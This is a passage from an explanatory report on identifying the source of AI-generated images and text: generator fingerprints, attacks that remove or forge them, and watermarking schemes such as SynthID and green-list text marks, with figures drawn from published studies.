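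A generator may also fail to reproduce the statistics of real photographs. *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) reviews several such failures. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal numbers within a moderate range and tend to leave fewer very dark or very bright pixels than a camera would. Fine detail is also often too weak. These departures from real photographs help with attribution only if they differ between generators, since a departure common to all generators shows only that a picture is synthetic.

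### From camera noise to generator noise

Forensic analysts used fixed noise patterns to identify cameras long before they applied the idea to generators. The pixels in a camera sensor differ slightly in how they respond to light, so the sensor leaves a faint pattern in every photograph, much as a radio's hardware does in its signal. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) describes the standard test, which dates from 2006. The analyst subtracts a smoothed copy of a photograph from the original, which leaves the noise. The average noise of several photographs from one camera is that camera's fingerprint. A new photograph matches if its noise correlates strongly enough with the fingerprint.

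In 2019, researchers successfully used the same procedure on GANs. They assumed the noise was *additive*, meaning the generator adds the same pattern whatever the picture shows. A camera sensor's pattern, by contrast, depends on how much light reaches each pixel.

Klier and Baier tested this assumption on pictures from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4. The correlation between noise and brightness averaged about −0.5 for both these pictures and smartphone photographs, so dark areas were noisier in both. The noise of AI images is therefore not mainly additive, perhaps because the generators learned this pattern from photographs in their training data. A masker that subtracts one fixed pattern from every picture would probably leave part of the fingerprint behind (own inference).

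The camera test identified the generators easily, but only when the picture and the fingerprint had the same resolution. Analysts usually count a score above 60 as a match. Firefly pictures had a median score of about 60,600 against a Firefly fingerprint of the same resolution and about 32 against one of a different resolution. A verifier therefore needs a separate fingerprint for every resolution that a generator offers.

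The test also falsely matched generated pictures to phones. Klier and Baier compared the generated pictures with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones, and the score exceeded 60 in 61% of the comparisons for Firefly and all of those for ChatGPT. An analyst following the standard procedure could therefore have attributed a generated picture to a suspect's phone. An anomaly in the corner of the generated pictures caused the false matches, which disappeared when the researchers used only the centre of each picture. The median score for true matches stayed above 3,000. The test used only about 150 generated pictures, and some of the phones were rather old, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

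### Reading the fingerprint

Other tests use the pixel values directly. A computer stores each colour value as an eight-digit binary number from 0 to 255. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, keep only the last three digits, which contribute at most 7 to the value. They then set the value to 0 if all three digits are zero and to 255 otherwise. This discards most of what the picture shows and leaves a noise pattern, which a neural network compares with examples from known generators.

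With ten examples per generator, the best match came from the right source for an average of 54% of the pictures, compared with 11% for guessing among eight generators and real photographs. The method recognised 98.5% of the pictures from BigGAN, but only 24% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13% of those from Wukong. The last two are *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The average rose to 88.7% when Wang and colleagues put all the diffusion models except Midjourney into one group, so the kind of generator was much easier to recognise than the particular model.

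A verifier can also use the frequency spectrum, which shows how much of a picture is broad shapes and how much is fine detail. *PRISM* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2025) divides the spectrum of each colour into 64 rings, from coarse to fine, and calculates the average strength and phase in each, which gives 384 numbers per picture (own calculation). A statistical method then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the generators. In a test with six text-to-image models, it identified the right model for 92% of the pictures, and none of the test prompts had appeared in training. On four older collections of pictures, accuracy was between 76% and 89%.

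The most accurate tests let a neural network find the useful patterns itself. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports 98.9% accuracy for 25 generators with such a network, which needs only the picture. As with raw radio samples, the drawback is that nobody knows in advance which details the network relies on or how easily they change.

### Ten copies of one generator

Yu and colleagues also ran a test much like HidePrint's test with ten radios. They trained ten copies of ProGAN, a GAN, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 pictures from each copy and 100,000 real photographs. Random guessing among these eleven sources would be right 9.1% of the time. On unaltered pictures, the classifier identified the correct source for 99.1% of faces and 97.0% of bedrooms.

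They then altered the test pictures in several ways, trained the classifier further on pictures with the same kind of change, and tested it again.

| Change to the picture | Faces, before retraining | Faces, after | Bedrooms, before | Bedrooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.1% | 93.0% | 11.8% | 95.3% |
| JPEG compression | 8.8% | 88.0% | 24.7% | 92.4% |
| Blur | 49.6% | 97.2% | 74.5% | 96.7% |
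| Cropping | 46.8% | 98.3% | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Changed lighting | 94.0% | 98.7% | 62.2% | 97.4% |
| Random combination | 19.3% | 72.6% | 24.4% | 83.4% |

Faint noise reduced attribution accuracy on face images to chance. The PSNR was between 35 and 41 dB (own calculation, assuming colour values from 0 to 255). Retraining the classifier on noisy images brought accuracy back to 93.0%, so most of the fingerprint information was still in the images and the classifier had failed only because it had not been trained on noisy ones.

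The recovery was larger than in the radio experiment, where training on masked signals raised accuracy to only 66%. It is also more convincing, because a generator makes each picture separately, whereas the radio experiment's training and test pictures came from the same recordings. But Yu and colleagues assumed that the verifier knew which kind of change to expect and could produce as many altered examples as it needed.

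Combined changes did more lasting damage. Retraining still raised accuracy for faces from 19.3% to 72.6%, although Yu and colleagues call the recovery "minimal". They applied each of the five changes to a picture with a probability of 50%, so a quarter of the pictures had neither noise nor compression (own calculation). That probably explains why accuracy before retraining was higher than for noise alone. It also means the pictures with the most changes were probably harder to recognise than the 72.6% suggests.

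The fingerprint is hard to remove partly because it is spread over the whole picture. The faces measured 128 by 128 pixels, but a network that combined evidence only from patches of 24 by 24 pixels reached 99.2% accuracy. Another network, given only the broad shapes that remain when a face is shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, was right 67% of the time. Cropping therefore destroys little of the evidence, and the sharp drop in accuracy before retraining came mostly from the mismatch between training and test images.

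A method based on camera noise recognised 89.4% of the unaltered faces and 57.9% of the noisy ones, on which the neural network did no better than chance. But retraining raised its score on noisy faces only to 63.8%. The camera method averages many pictures into one fixed pattern, so it depends less on delicate details but also gains less from new examples.

These results are for small pictures from long-outdated generators. Verifiers now often include altered pictures in training from the start. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, a network trained this way identified 98.0% of unaltered pictures, 0.9 percentage points fewer than without the altered pictures. Its accuracy declined only gradually with compression, blur, resizing and cropping, and was lowest under heavy blur. These four changes did not include added noise, the closest equivalent of HidePrint, so it is unclear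 how well the network would handle it.

Preparation works less well when the verifier doesn't know how a picture has been processed. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) points out that pictures usually pass through social platforms, which process them in unknown ways. One promising group of methods needs no classifier training and reduces a picture to a few overall measurements. These methods do well on clean pictures, but compression and noise can still shift the measurements enough to obscure the differences between generators.

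### How much the attacker knows

Unlike ordinary compression and noise, deliberate fingerprint removal can target a particular attribution test. Yao and Juarez studied such removal using 14 attribution methods and 12 face generators, including GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models. They distinguished three levels of attacker knowledge.

An attacker with full knowledge has the verifier's detector and can calculate which small pixel changes will mislead it. An attacker with partial knowledge knows only which generators are candidates. They train their own classifier on images from those generators, calculate a change that misleads it, and hope the change also misleads the verifier's detector. The least informed attacker applies ordinary image processing, such as noise or blur.

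All the changes were small, with an average PSNR above 35 dB and low LPIPS values. Yao and Juarez attacked only pictures that the method had attributed correctly, and counted a removal as successful if the method then attributed the picture to any other generator. The table gives the share of successful removals for six of the methods.

| What the method measures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Full knowledge | Own classifier | Mild noise | Blur | Resizing |
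|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98.5% | 100% | 78% | 0.7% | 37% | 49% |
| Frequencies in small blocks | 94.9% | 100% | 93% | 22% | 59% | 81% |
| How often pairs of pixel values occur together | 91.0% | 98% | 85% | 28% | 38% | 51% |
| How fast fine detail weakens | 79.0% | 99% | 99.8% | 40% | 91% | 99% |
| Noise, as in the camera test | 66.7% | 100% | 10% | 2% | 14% | 5% |
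| Difference from real photographs in the pixels | 63.8% | 91% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Attackers with full knowledge succeeded in removing the fingerprint from more than 80% of the images for 11 of the 14 methods (own count). Attackers with their own classifier exceeded 50% for nine methods, but this probably overstates their chances because Yao and Juarez tried several versions of each change and counted a success if any of them worked. An attacker without access to the verifier's detector could not tell which version had worked (own inference).

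Mild noise changed under 1% of the most accurate method's attributions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the seemingly opposite finding of Yu and colleagues, who used stronger noise and ten copies of one generator, which are much harder to tell apart than twelve different generators. Neither result shows that noise in general destroys a fingerprint or leaves it intact.

The same method's results for blur and compression varied greatly between runs, and the researchers retrained it for each run. Compression changed 34% of the attributions on average, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. A spread that large is possible with three runs but not with the five that the paper describes, and only if compression changed nearly all attributions in one run and almost none in the other two (own calculation). The average is therefore a poor guide to any single detector. If two verifiers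 trained the same network on the same generators, compression might change nearly all of one detector's attributions and almost none of the other's.

The two methods at the bottom of the table resisted every attacker except one with full knowledge. The fifth, the camera method, had also withstood noise best in the 2018 experiments, but it misattributes a third of pictures even when they are unaltered. None of the 14 methods was both accurate and robust at every level of attacker knowledge.

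Forgery was harder than removal. An attacker with full knowledge could get a picture attributed to a chosen generator more than 97% of the time for four of the methods, including the most accurate one. Attackers with only their own classifier succeeded at most 26% of the time. Against the most accurate method they reached 5.7%, which is no better than chance. Removal worked for 78% of pictures, so if the wrong attributions were spread evenly over the 11 other generators, about 7% of pictures would go to any given one (own calculation). Even an accidental misattribution can harm the company whose model the verifier names.

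Yao and Juarez did not retrain the 14 methods on attacked pictures, just as HidePrint was tested against an eavesdropper who knew only clean signals. A verifier trained on attacked pictures might do better, and Yao and Juarez suggest this training as a next step. An attacker with full knowledge of the new detector could then recalculate the change to the picture, as the transmitter recalculated its change in the simulation by Yuan and Sahay.

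They also tested only small changes to the existing pixels. An attacker might have a second image model rebuild the picture, as Zhao and colleagues did to remove watermarks. That would probably add the second model's fingerprint to whatever remained of the first (own inference). A verifier who can no longer identify the generator may still recognise that the picture is synthetic, because many generators share the same general flaws.

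### A secret choice of pixels

The attacks with full knowledge work because the attacker can run the verifier's test. Yao and Juarez designed SPRINT to prevent this. Each generator gets its own network, which has to predict 32 colour values at positions chosen secretly for that generator. To attribute a picture, the verifier runs all the networks and picks the generator whose network makes the smallest error.

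An attacker who knows how SPRINT works can build a copy with guessed positions. But there are 196,608 positions to choose from, so on average a guess contains only 0.005 of the right ones (own calculation). The copy learns to predict different values, and a change that misleads the copy rarely misleads the original.

In the test with the same 12 generators, SPRINT attributed 99.17% of unaltered pictures correctly. Attackers who used a copy of it based on guessed positions removed the fingerprint from 0.54% of pictures, and attackers who used their own ordinary classifier removed it from 1.02%. Yao and Juarez allowed the calculated changes to be twice as large as in their earlier study. Mild noise, blur, compression and resizing each removed the fingerprint from at most 1.24% of pictures. The most accurate of the older methods failed every time when the attacker knew its detector.

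SPRINT also distinguished six versions of one generator, StyleGAN2, that differed only in the number of training photographs and in how the developers had varied them. Its accuracy was 98.83%. Attempts to remove the fingerprint succeeded for about 1% of pictures or fewer, except for resizing, which succeeded for 2.35%. The test therefore doesn't rely only on coarse differences between types of generator.

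These results hold only while the positions remain secret. Yao and Juarez measured what happens if some of them leak.

| Positions known to the attacker | Successful removal | Successful forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 32 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 16 of 32 | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| 24 of 32 | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| 32 of 32 | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Leaking a few positions does little harm, but an attacker who knows half of them can remove the fingerprint from one picture in six. To test whether any kind of secrecy would protect a fingerprint, Yao and Juarez also hid 31 of the 63 numbers that an older method uses. Attackers who saw only the other 32 still succeeded for 76% of pictures. The method's accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, from 94% to 77%. Hiding numbers from the attacker should not lower accuracy if the verifier still uses them, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

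The second condition is that the attacker cannot query the detector. In all the experiments, the attacker prepared the change in advance and had one attempt. A public website that named the source of any uploaded picture would break this condition, because an attacker could keep altering the picture until the answer changed. The experiments don't show how many attempts that would take.

SPRINT's secret resembles the seed in HidePrint's selective disclosure, but in HidePrint the radio that does the masking holds the seed and shares it with friendly receivers, while in SPRINT the verifier keeps the secret from the person who does the masking. An eavesdropper may be able to work out the radio's noise level from the signal, but the picture contains no clue to SPRINT's chosen positions because SPRINT doesn't change it.

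The radio can select a new noise level in every time slot with almost no effort, whereas a SPRINT verifier who suspects a leak has to choose new positions and train new networks. The new networks would also work on old pictures, because those pictures already contain the fingerprint (own inference). To train them, the verifier needs continued access to the generator or a stock of pictures known for certain to have come from it.

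Secrecy causes a problem if the attribution becomes evidence. A provider or defendant who disputes the result will want an independent expert to repeat the test, and the expert will need the secret positions to do so. Each generator has its own positions, so the verifier can disclose one set without exposing the others, but SPRINT would then no longer be reliable for new pictures from that generator. Anyone, including an attacker, can check ordinary fingerprints, so they don't have this drawback.

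SPRINT also requires a list of candidate models, and the verifier must be able to generate many pictures from each, which rules out private models and those that have gone offline. An open test does not need a complete list, and Yao and Juarez tried one with the six versions of StyleGAN2. At a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine pictures, the test wrongly accepted an average of 2.2% of pictures from the other versions, with most of the errors in a few pairs of similar versions. An auditor who suspects that a provider has switched models can request many pictures and pool the results, but an analyst with one suspect picture cannot do this and is limited by the error rate for the pair in question. Yao and Juarez did not try the open test against an attacker, and all the pictures in the SPRINT experiments were faces of 256 by 256 pixels.

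## Watermarks in generated images

A provider can keep its images traceable with a watermark instead of relying on accidental flaws. It can add the watermark to the finished pixels, build it into the generator's weights, or hide it in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The choice affects who can leave the watermark out and which edits damage it.

### In the finished pixels

Google's SynthID-Image adds a watermark to an image after it has been generated. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks together, one to add the mark and one to detect it, so that the mark could still be detected after editing but viewers would not notice it. The pattern depends on the image, which makes it hard to copy a mark from one image to another.

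Google adds the mark after generating the image, so the same system works for all its image models, present and future. If the mark depended on each generator's inner workings, Google would have to run many detectors or train one to cover them all. The drawback is that the mark slightly changes every picture. The change is hardest to hide in drawings, logos and other pictures with few colours, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked.

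Plain noise barely disturbs a watermark that covers the whole picture. Suppose a secret pattern raises or lowers each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 pixel picture by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255. Somebody then adds noise with a standard deviation of 25, enough to make the picture visibly grainy. A verifier who knows the pattern can add up all the values, reversing the sign wherever the pattern lowered them. The rule from the radio experiments, d × √n ÷ s, gives a separation of about 35, so the mark is still unmistakable. If the pattern carried a 136-bit message, with about 5,800 values for each bit, the verifier would still read 99.9% of the bits correctly (own calculation, ignoring the picture's own detail, which a real decoder has to filter out).

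An image watermark's decoder is usually trained on edited pictures, so it is already a noise-aware verifier, unlike the eavesdropper that HidePrint defeated. Moving the pixels can do more damage than adding noise. After a rotation or a crop, the pixel values no longer line up with the watermark pattern, and a decoder not trained for this compares the wrong values.

### SynthID in use

Google counted more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID watermarks by May 2026 (Rijo, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, 2026) and 180 billion by October (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). The European Broadcasting Union reports that OpenAI now also puts SynthID marks into output from ChatGPT, its programming interface and its coding tool Codex.

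*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public website for checking watermarks in October. The site recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Apple is to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

A detector that covers more companies gives a less specific positive result. The result means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file, but the model could belong to any of several companies. A real photograph edited with such a model can also test positive. Older tools cover fewer companies, so their positive results identify the source more precisely. Simons explains that Google's Gemini app finds only Google's marks, and OpenAI's website finds only OpenAI's.

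A negative result proves little, because the picture may come from a company that does not use SynthID or had not yet adopted it, or heavy editing may have weakened the mark. Google also acknowledges on the site that in very rare cases the detector finds a mark in a file that never had one.

A public detector also gives maskers a way to test their changes. Rijo reports that Google sets daily limits, bans automated bulk checking and keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. Gowal and colleagues had already listed query limits as a protection. The limits make it harder to study the detector with thousands of altered pictures, but they hinder someone masking a single picture less (own inference).

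The detector matters more now that fewer pictures have a visible label. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reports that since August 2026, Google has let users remove the visible watermark from its AI pictures, though the invisible one stays.

### In the generator's weights

Adding a watermark in a separate step offers little protection when a model is public, because people who run the model themselves can skip that step. The developer can instead change the generator so that every picture it makes carries the watermark.

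Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, hid the same 100-bit message in every training picture and then trained the generators as usual. The generators reproduced the message in the pictures they produced. The researchers call this mark an artificial fingerprint, but it is deliberate and therefore a watermark in the sense used here. A decoder read at least 98% of the bits correctly for all but one combination of generator and training set, and 93% for that one.

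The mark hardly affected image quality. On one set of faces, the generator's FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, rose only from 14.09 to 14.38. But the method worked only with messages hidden by a neural network. With two older techniques, which alter the numbers stored in a JPEG file, only 51% and 53% of the bits came out right, about the same as guessing.

This approach requires training a new generator for every message, which is too slow for a distributor with many users. *WOUAF* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2023) instead adjusted the last part of Stable Diffusion, the network that turns the model's internal numbers into pixels. After the system was trained once, it could produce each user's copy, with its own 32-bit message, in less than a second. A decoder read 99% of the bits correctly in pictures from these copies.

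A watermark built into a model's weights appears in each generated image as a pattern in the pixels. Noise affects it as it would any other watermark, and a decoder trained on noisy images can allow for the noise. Users can't leave the mark out, but they can still mask it afterwards. They also have the model itself and can train it further, which Kim and colleagues list as one way to remove the mark.

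### In the starting noise

The provider can choose a diffusion model's starting numbers so that they look random but follow a secret pattern. To check a picture, the verifier runs the model backwards to estimate the starting numbers and compares them with the pattern. This takes far more computation than running a decoder once. The provider does not alter the finished picture, so the mark need not reduce its quality. However, Gowal and colleagues warn that some such methods make a model's pictures less varied.

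Noise added to the finished picture makes the verifier's estimates less accurate, but the errors largely average out. If the pattern fixes the signs of 16,384 starting numbers and the verifier recovers only 60% of them correctly, it finds about 9,830 matches. An unmarked picture would give about 8,192 matches with a standard deviation of 64, so the marked picture's count is more than 25 standard deviations higher (own calculation, assuming independent errors).

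Cropping and resizing can be a greater threat here too, because the recovered numbers no longer line up with the pattern. Goonatilake and Ateniese describe a case in which this erased the watermark but barely changed how the picture looked.

The mark they studied uses a *pseudorandom code* (PRC), a pattern designed to look like ordinary starting noise to anyone without the key. The practical version falls short. Goonatilake and Ateniese cite an analysis that distinguished it from ordinary noise in about four million operations, which is very little work for a computer.

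### Counting matching bits

If the mark carries a message, the verifier can test for it by counting matching bits. Take a message of 48 bits, and let the test flag a picture if at least 41 of the decoded bits match. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches by chance half the time, so the false-positive rate is

[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] ÷ 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000003

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. This is about 3 in 10 million (own calculation). In their 2020 study, Yu and colleagues used the same kind of test but usually accepted a match if its probability by chance was below 5%. That is enough to show that a message is present across many pictures, but it could flag almost one unmarked picture in 20.

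If masking lowers the bit accuracy to 75%, a marked picture has 36 matching bits on average and reaches the required 41 only about 6% of the time. But a verifier with ten pictures that carry the same message can count all 480 bits together. It then needs 295 matches for the same false-positive rate, and the ten masked pictures have 360 on average (own calculation).

| Bits still correct after masking | Single pictures found | Groups of ten found |
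|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Practically all |
| 75% | 6% | Practically all |
| 60% | 0.01% | 27% |

At 60%, the verifier needs about 30 pictures to find the mark 99% of the time (own calculation, like the table).

These figures assume that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin flips, and that bits and errors are independent within and between pictures. Gowal and colleagues warn that real decoders usually do not produce fair coin flips, so they set their threshold using real unmarked pictures.

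Dependence between pictures can be an even bigger problem for pooling. Ten unmarked photographs of the same scene might all decode to the same 48 bits. They would then pass the pooled test whenever at least 30 of those bits matched by chance, which is about 6% of the time instead of 3 in 10 million (own calculation). A verifier who pools pictures should therefore also measure the false-positive rate on groups of similar unmarked pictures.

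The risk of a false match also grows with the number of possible sources. If a provider has a million customers, each with a random message, an unmarked picture has a 27% chance of matching at least one of those messages in 41 bits or more (own calculation). Kim and colleagues point out that 32 bits are enough to number more than four billion users. But if a distributor used all those numbers, every unmarked picture would decode to some user's number.

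### Noise, compression and regeneration compared

WAVES, a 2024 benchmark, tested image watermarks against ordinary distortions, regeneration by another model, and changes designed to mislead a detector. Gowal and colleagues object that it left out several kinds of noise. In their own test, they marked 10,000 photographs with each of eight watermarks and applied 30 kinds of edits, limited to strengths at which human raters considered the content preserved. For each watermark, they set one detection threshold so that an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures were wrongly flagged across the strongest edits.

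The table gives the share of marks that the detectors still found after the strongest edits. SynthID-O is the version of SynthID for partners, and the other four watermarks are public. The table lists all five from the fewest visible flaws to the most, as judged by people in a separate test.

| Watermark | Noise | Quality loss, such as compression | Moved pixels | Several edits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
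| SynthID-O | 99.96% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 98% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 98% | 99.98% | 52% | 31% |
| InvisMark | 81–82% | 76–77% | 50% | 7–8% |
| WAM | 100% | 99% | 76% | 56% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 100% | 15–16% | 27–28% |

Noise and compression hid few of these marks, except InvisMark's. Adding plain noise to a picture, the closest equivalent of HidePrint, would therefore be a poor way to mask most of them. Moving pixels and combining edits did far more damage to the four public watermarks. StegaStamp, the easiest to see, withstood noise perfectly but lost most of its marks when the pixels moved.

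Google tested its own product here and used its competitors' public versions with their default settings. The large differences are probably real, but a neutral tester might find smaller ones.

Finding a watermark is easier than reading its message. After the strongest combined edits, SynthID-O's dedicated detector found 98% of the marks, but a test that counted message bits found only 92%. This matters for attribution because providers use the message to tell partners or customers apart.

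Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces many errors at Google's scale. According to Rijo, people run a million checks a day with Google's tools. If all the files were unmarked and the tools used the same threshold as the benchmark, they would wrongly identify about 1,000 files a day as marked (own calculation).

Regeneration, which the theorem by Zhao and colleagues addresses, is harder to withstand because it replaces the image's fine detail instead of adding noise to it. Gowal and colleagues made SynthID robust to weak forms of regeneration but give no detection rates for these attacks.

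Goonatilake and Ateniese tested regeneration against the PRC mark. After light regeneration, the verifier still detected the mark in 184 of 186 pictures, and the median LPIPS was 0.066, so the pictures had hardly changed. After stronger regeneration, guided by the layout and content of the original, the verifier detected the mark in only 166 of 500 pictures. The median LPIPS was 0.120, still well below the researchers' limit of 0.35. These rates are not directly comparable with Google's, because the watermark and detector were different, but they show that stronger regeneration can remove most marks with a modest loss of quality.

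### Traces of removal

Removing a watermark can leave its own trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese studied such traces from six removal methods in a paper that first appeared in May 2026. They ran the five methods with public code themselves, and for the sixth they used pictures that its developers had released.

The researchers started with about 158,000 photographs, artworks and generated pictures. For three of the methods, they left half of these clean and watermarked the other half. The other methods were slower or worked only with pictures from certain models, so the researchers used smaller, separate collections for them. They also compressed, rotated, blurred or otherwise edited a sample from each half. The last column of the table shows how often each method's detector recognised its watermarked pictures at a target false-positive rate of 1%.

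| Kind of removal | Watermark gone | Median LPIPS | Within the LPIPS limit | Trace detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated distortion of the pixels | 186 of 186 | 0.217 | 100 of 100 | 99.92% |
| Light regeneration | 2 of 186 | 0.066 | 100 of 100 | 99.82% |
| Guided regeneration | 334 of 500 | 0.120 | 100 of 100 | 99.95% |
| Changes to the estimated starting noise | 168 of 168 | 0.426 | 6 of 100 | 99.59% |
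| Repeated repainting of small areas | 123 of 123 | 0.357 | 47 of 100 | 99.09% |

Light regeneration left almost every watermark in place, yet the detector recognised nearly all of the regenerated images as processed. The processing therefore leaves a detectable trace whether or not it removes the watermark.

The detectors might have recognised only that a generative model had processed the picture. To check, the researchers tested them on pictures given a lighter, harmless version of the same processing. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of these, so light processing alone rarely triggered them. A heavier but innocent use of the same technology, such as AI restoration of an old photograph, might trigger them more often (own inference).

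Ordinary recompression weakens the trace. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an earlier version of the detector for calculated distortion found 96.6% of the processed pictures after mild compression, but only 74.5% after stronger compression. A detector trained specifically on compressed pictures might do better.

Goonatilake and Ateniese also tried to remove the watermark without leaving a trace. They used two detectors of their own to guide the repainting method towards pictures that looked unprocessed, then tested 30 results with a third detector not used in the search. The watermark was gone from 26 pictures, but the third detector flagged all 26. It did not flag the other four, which still had their watermarks. The test was small and the search limited, so a better method might succeed.

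In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied ten watermarks and 23 kinds of processing, twelve of which were ordinary changes to a picture's signal or geometry. Their detectors, trained on only 100 processed pictures for each kind of processing, recognised between 83% and 88% of new processed pictures on average, at a false-positive rate of 1%. For small pictures, when the comparison pictures were clean, the rate was about 91% with watermarks from the training data and 83% with unfamiliar ones. These rates are less certain than those of Goonatilake and Ateniese, because each test used only 100 unprocessed pictures, and a single unusual one could shift the threshold.

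### Attribution after the picture has changed

A removal trace can show which method somebody used. Goonatilake and Ateniese gave a simple classifier features from a detector trained on all six methods. The classifier could tell which method had been used on a picture, or that the picture was clean, with 97% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. Some of the sets contained different kinds of pictures, which probably made the task easier.

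Knowing how a watermark was removed hardly helps an investigator choose between two models whose users remove watermarks equally often. If the investigator thought one model was twice as likely to be the source, it is still twice as likely after they find a trace of the removal (own inference). The trace may raise the suspicion that the image came from a provider that uses watermarks, since other images have no watermark to remove. But someone could also run a removal tool on a real photograph to make it look fake.

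An investigator who screens many pictures will also get false alarms. If one picture in 1,000 had gone through a removal method, about ten of every eleven alarms from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be false (own calculation). Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend using the scores only for screening, not as proof of malicious removal or of a picture's origin.

The model may still be identifiable from other evidence in the picture. Some of its natural fingerprint may have survived, and the watermark may be weakened but still present. In the 48-bit example, a picture with 36 matching bits fails the test, but only about one in 2,800 unmarked pictures would have that many or more (own calculation, with the same independence assumption). Such a match would be far too weak for searching millions of pictures, but it could support an attribution if there were already good reason to suspect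 one particular model. The public SynthID site reports only whether it found a mark, so an investigator would have to ask the provider for the underlying score.

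## Statistical watermarks in generated text

In most text watermarks, as in the image watermarks hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise, the provider replaces ordinary randomness with randomness that depends on a secret key. In text, this randomness selects between words that would do equally well, and a person who rewords the text can choose differently between those same words.

### How a key tilts the choice of words

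A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, based on the prompt and the text so far. The scores then become probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The software draws a token according to these probabilities and repeats the process for the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word might be "overcast" or "grey", and the choice would make little difference to the reader.

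*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a *green-list* watermark, which biases the choice of each token. Before each draw, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random and depends on the previous token, but anyone who knows the rule can reproduce it. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token and draws as usual.

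If δ is 2 and a green word and a red word are equally likely, the watermark raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. If the red word instead starts at 99%, its probability falls only to 93% (own calculation). The watermark therefore mainly affects the text where several words are likely. A stricter version that never picks a red token would forbid "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red.

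To check a text, the verifier recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, which doesn't require the model. If g of T tokens are green, and chance alone would make a share γ of them green, the score is

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens above expectation, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. If γ = 0.5 and 75% of 200 tokens are green, z is 50 ÷ 7.07, or 7.1. At a threshold of 4, the test wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. If editing removes half of the excess, 62.5% of the tokens are still green, but z drops to 3.5 and the test no longer detects the watermark. In an 800-token text with 62.5% green tokens, z is 7.1 again.

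Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from a small model of the time. On average, 159.5 tokens were green, and 98.4% of the texts exceeded the threshold. The texts that didn't were mostly predictable ones, often passages the model had memorised.

The false-positive rate is calculated as if each token were an independent coin flip. If a person writes "Barack Obama" thirty times and "Obama" is green after "Barack", the test counts the same chance result thirty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

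### A tournament between candidate words

The green-list scheme favours certain words, which slightly distorts the model's output. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this on average. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament.

In a three-round tournament, the software first draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may be drawn several times. For each round, the key and the last four tokens of the text determine a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for every token. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the higher-scoring one in each pair, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with new scores for the four winners and then for the remaining two, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token.

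For a single round, the chosen word's average score is

0.5 + (1 − Σp²) ÷ 4

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all words. Two equally likely words give 0.625, whereas a word with a probability of 99% and one alternative give 0.505 (own calculation). Unmarked text averages 0.5. The verifier, who has the key, recalculates the scores for every token and round and checks whether their average is too high.

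Each round adds evidence of the watermark but leaves less choice among words for later rounds, which therefore add less evidence. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Averaged over all keys, every word keeps exactly the probability the model gave it, but the watermark makes different answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike.

To test whether watermarking affects quality, Google randomly assigned some Gemini chatbot requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, and their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

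This is unusually large-scale evidence that a watermark can be harmless to users. But the live test counts only people who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and a user who doesn't notice a wrong figure won't mark the answer down for it (own inference). The rater study covers correctness, but it used a small model and general questions.

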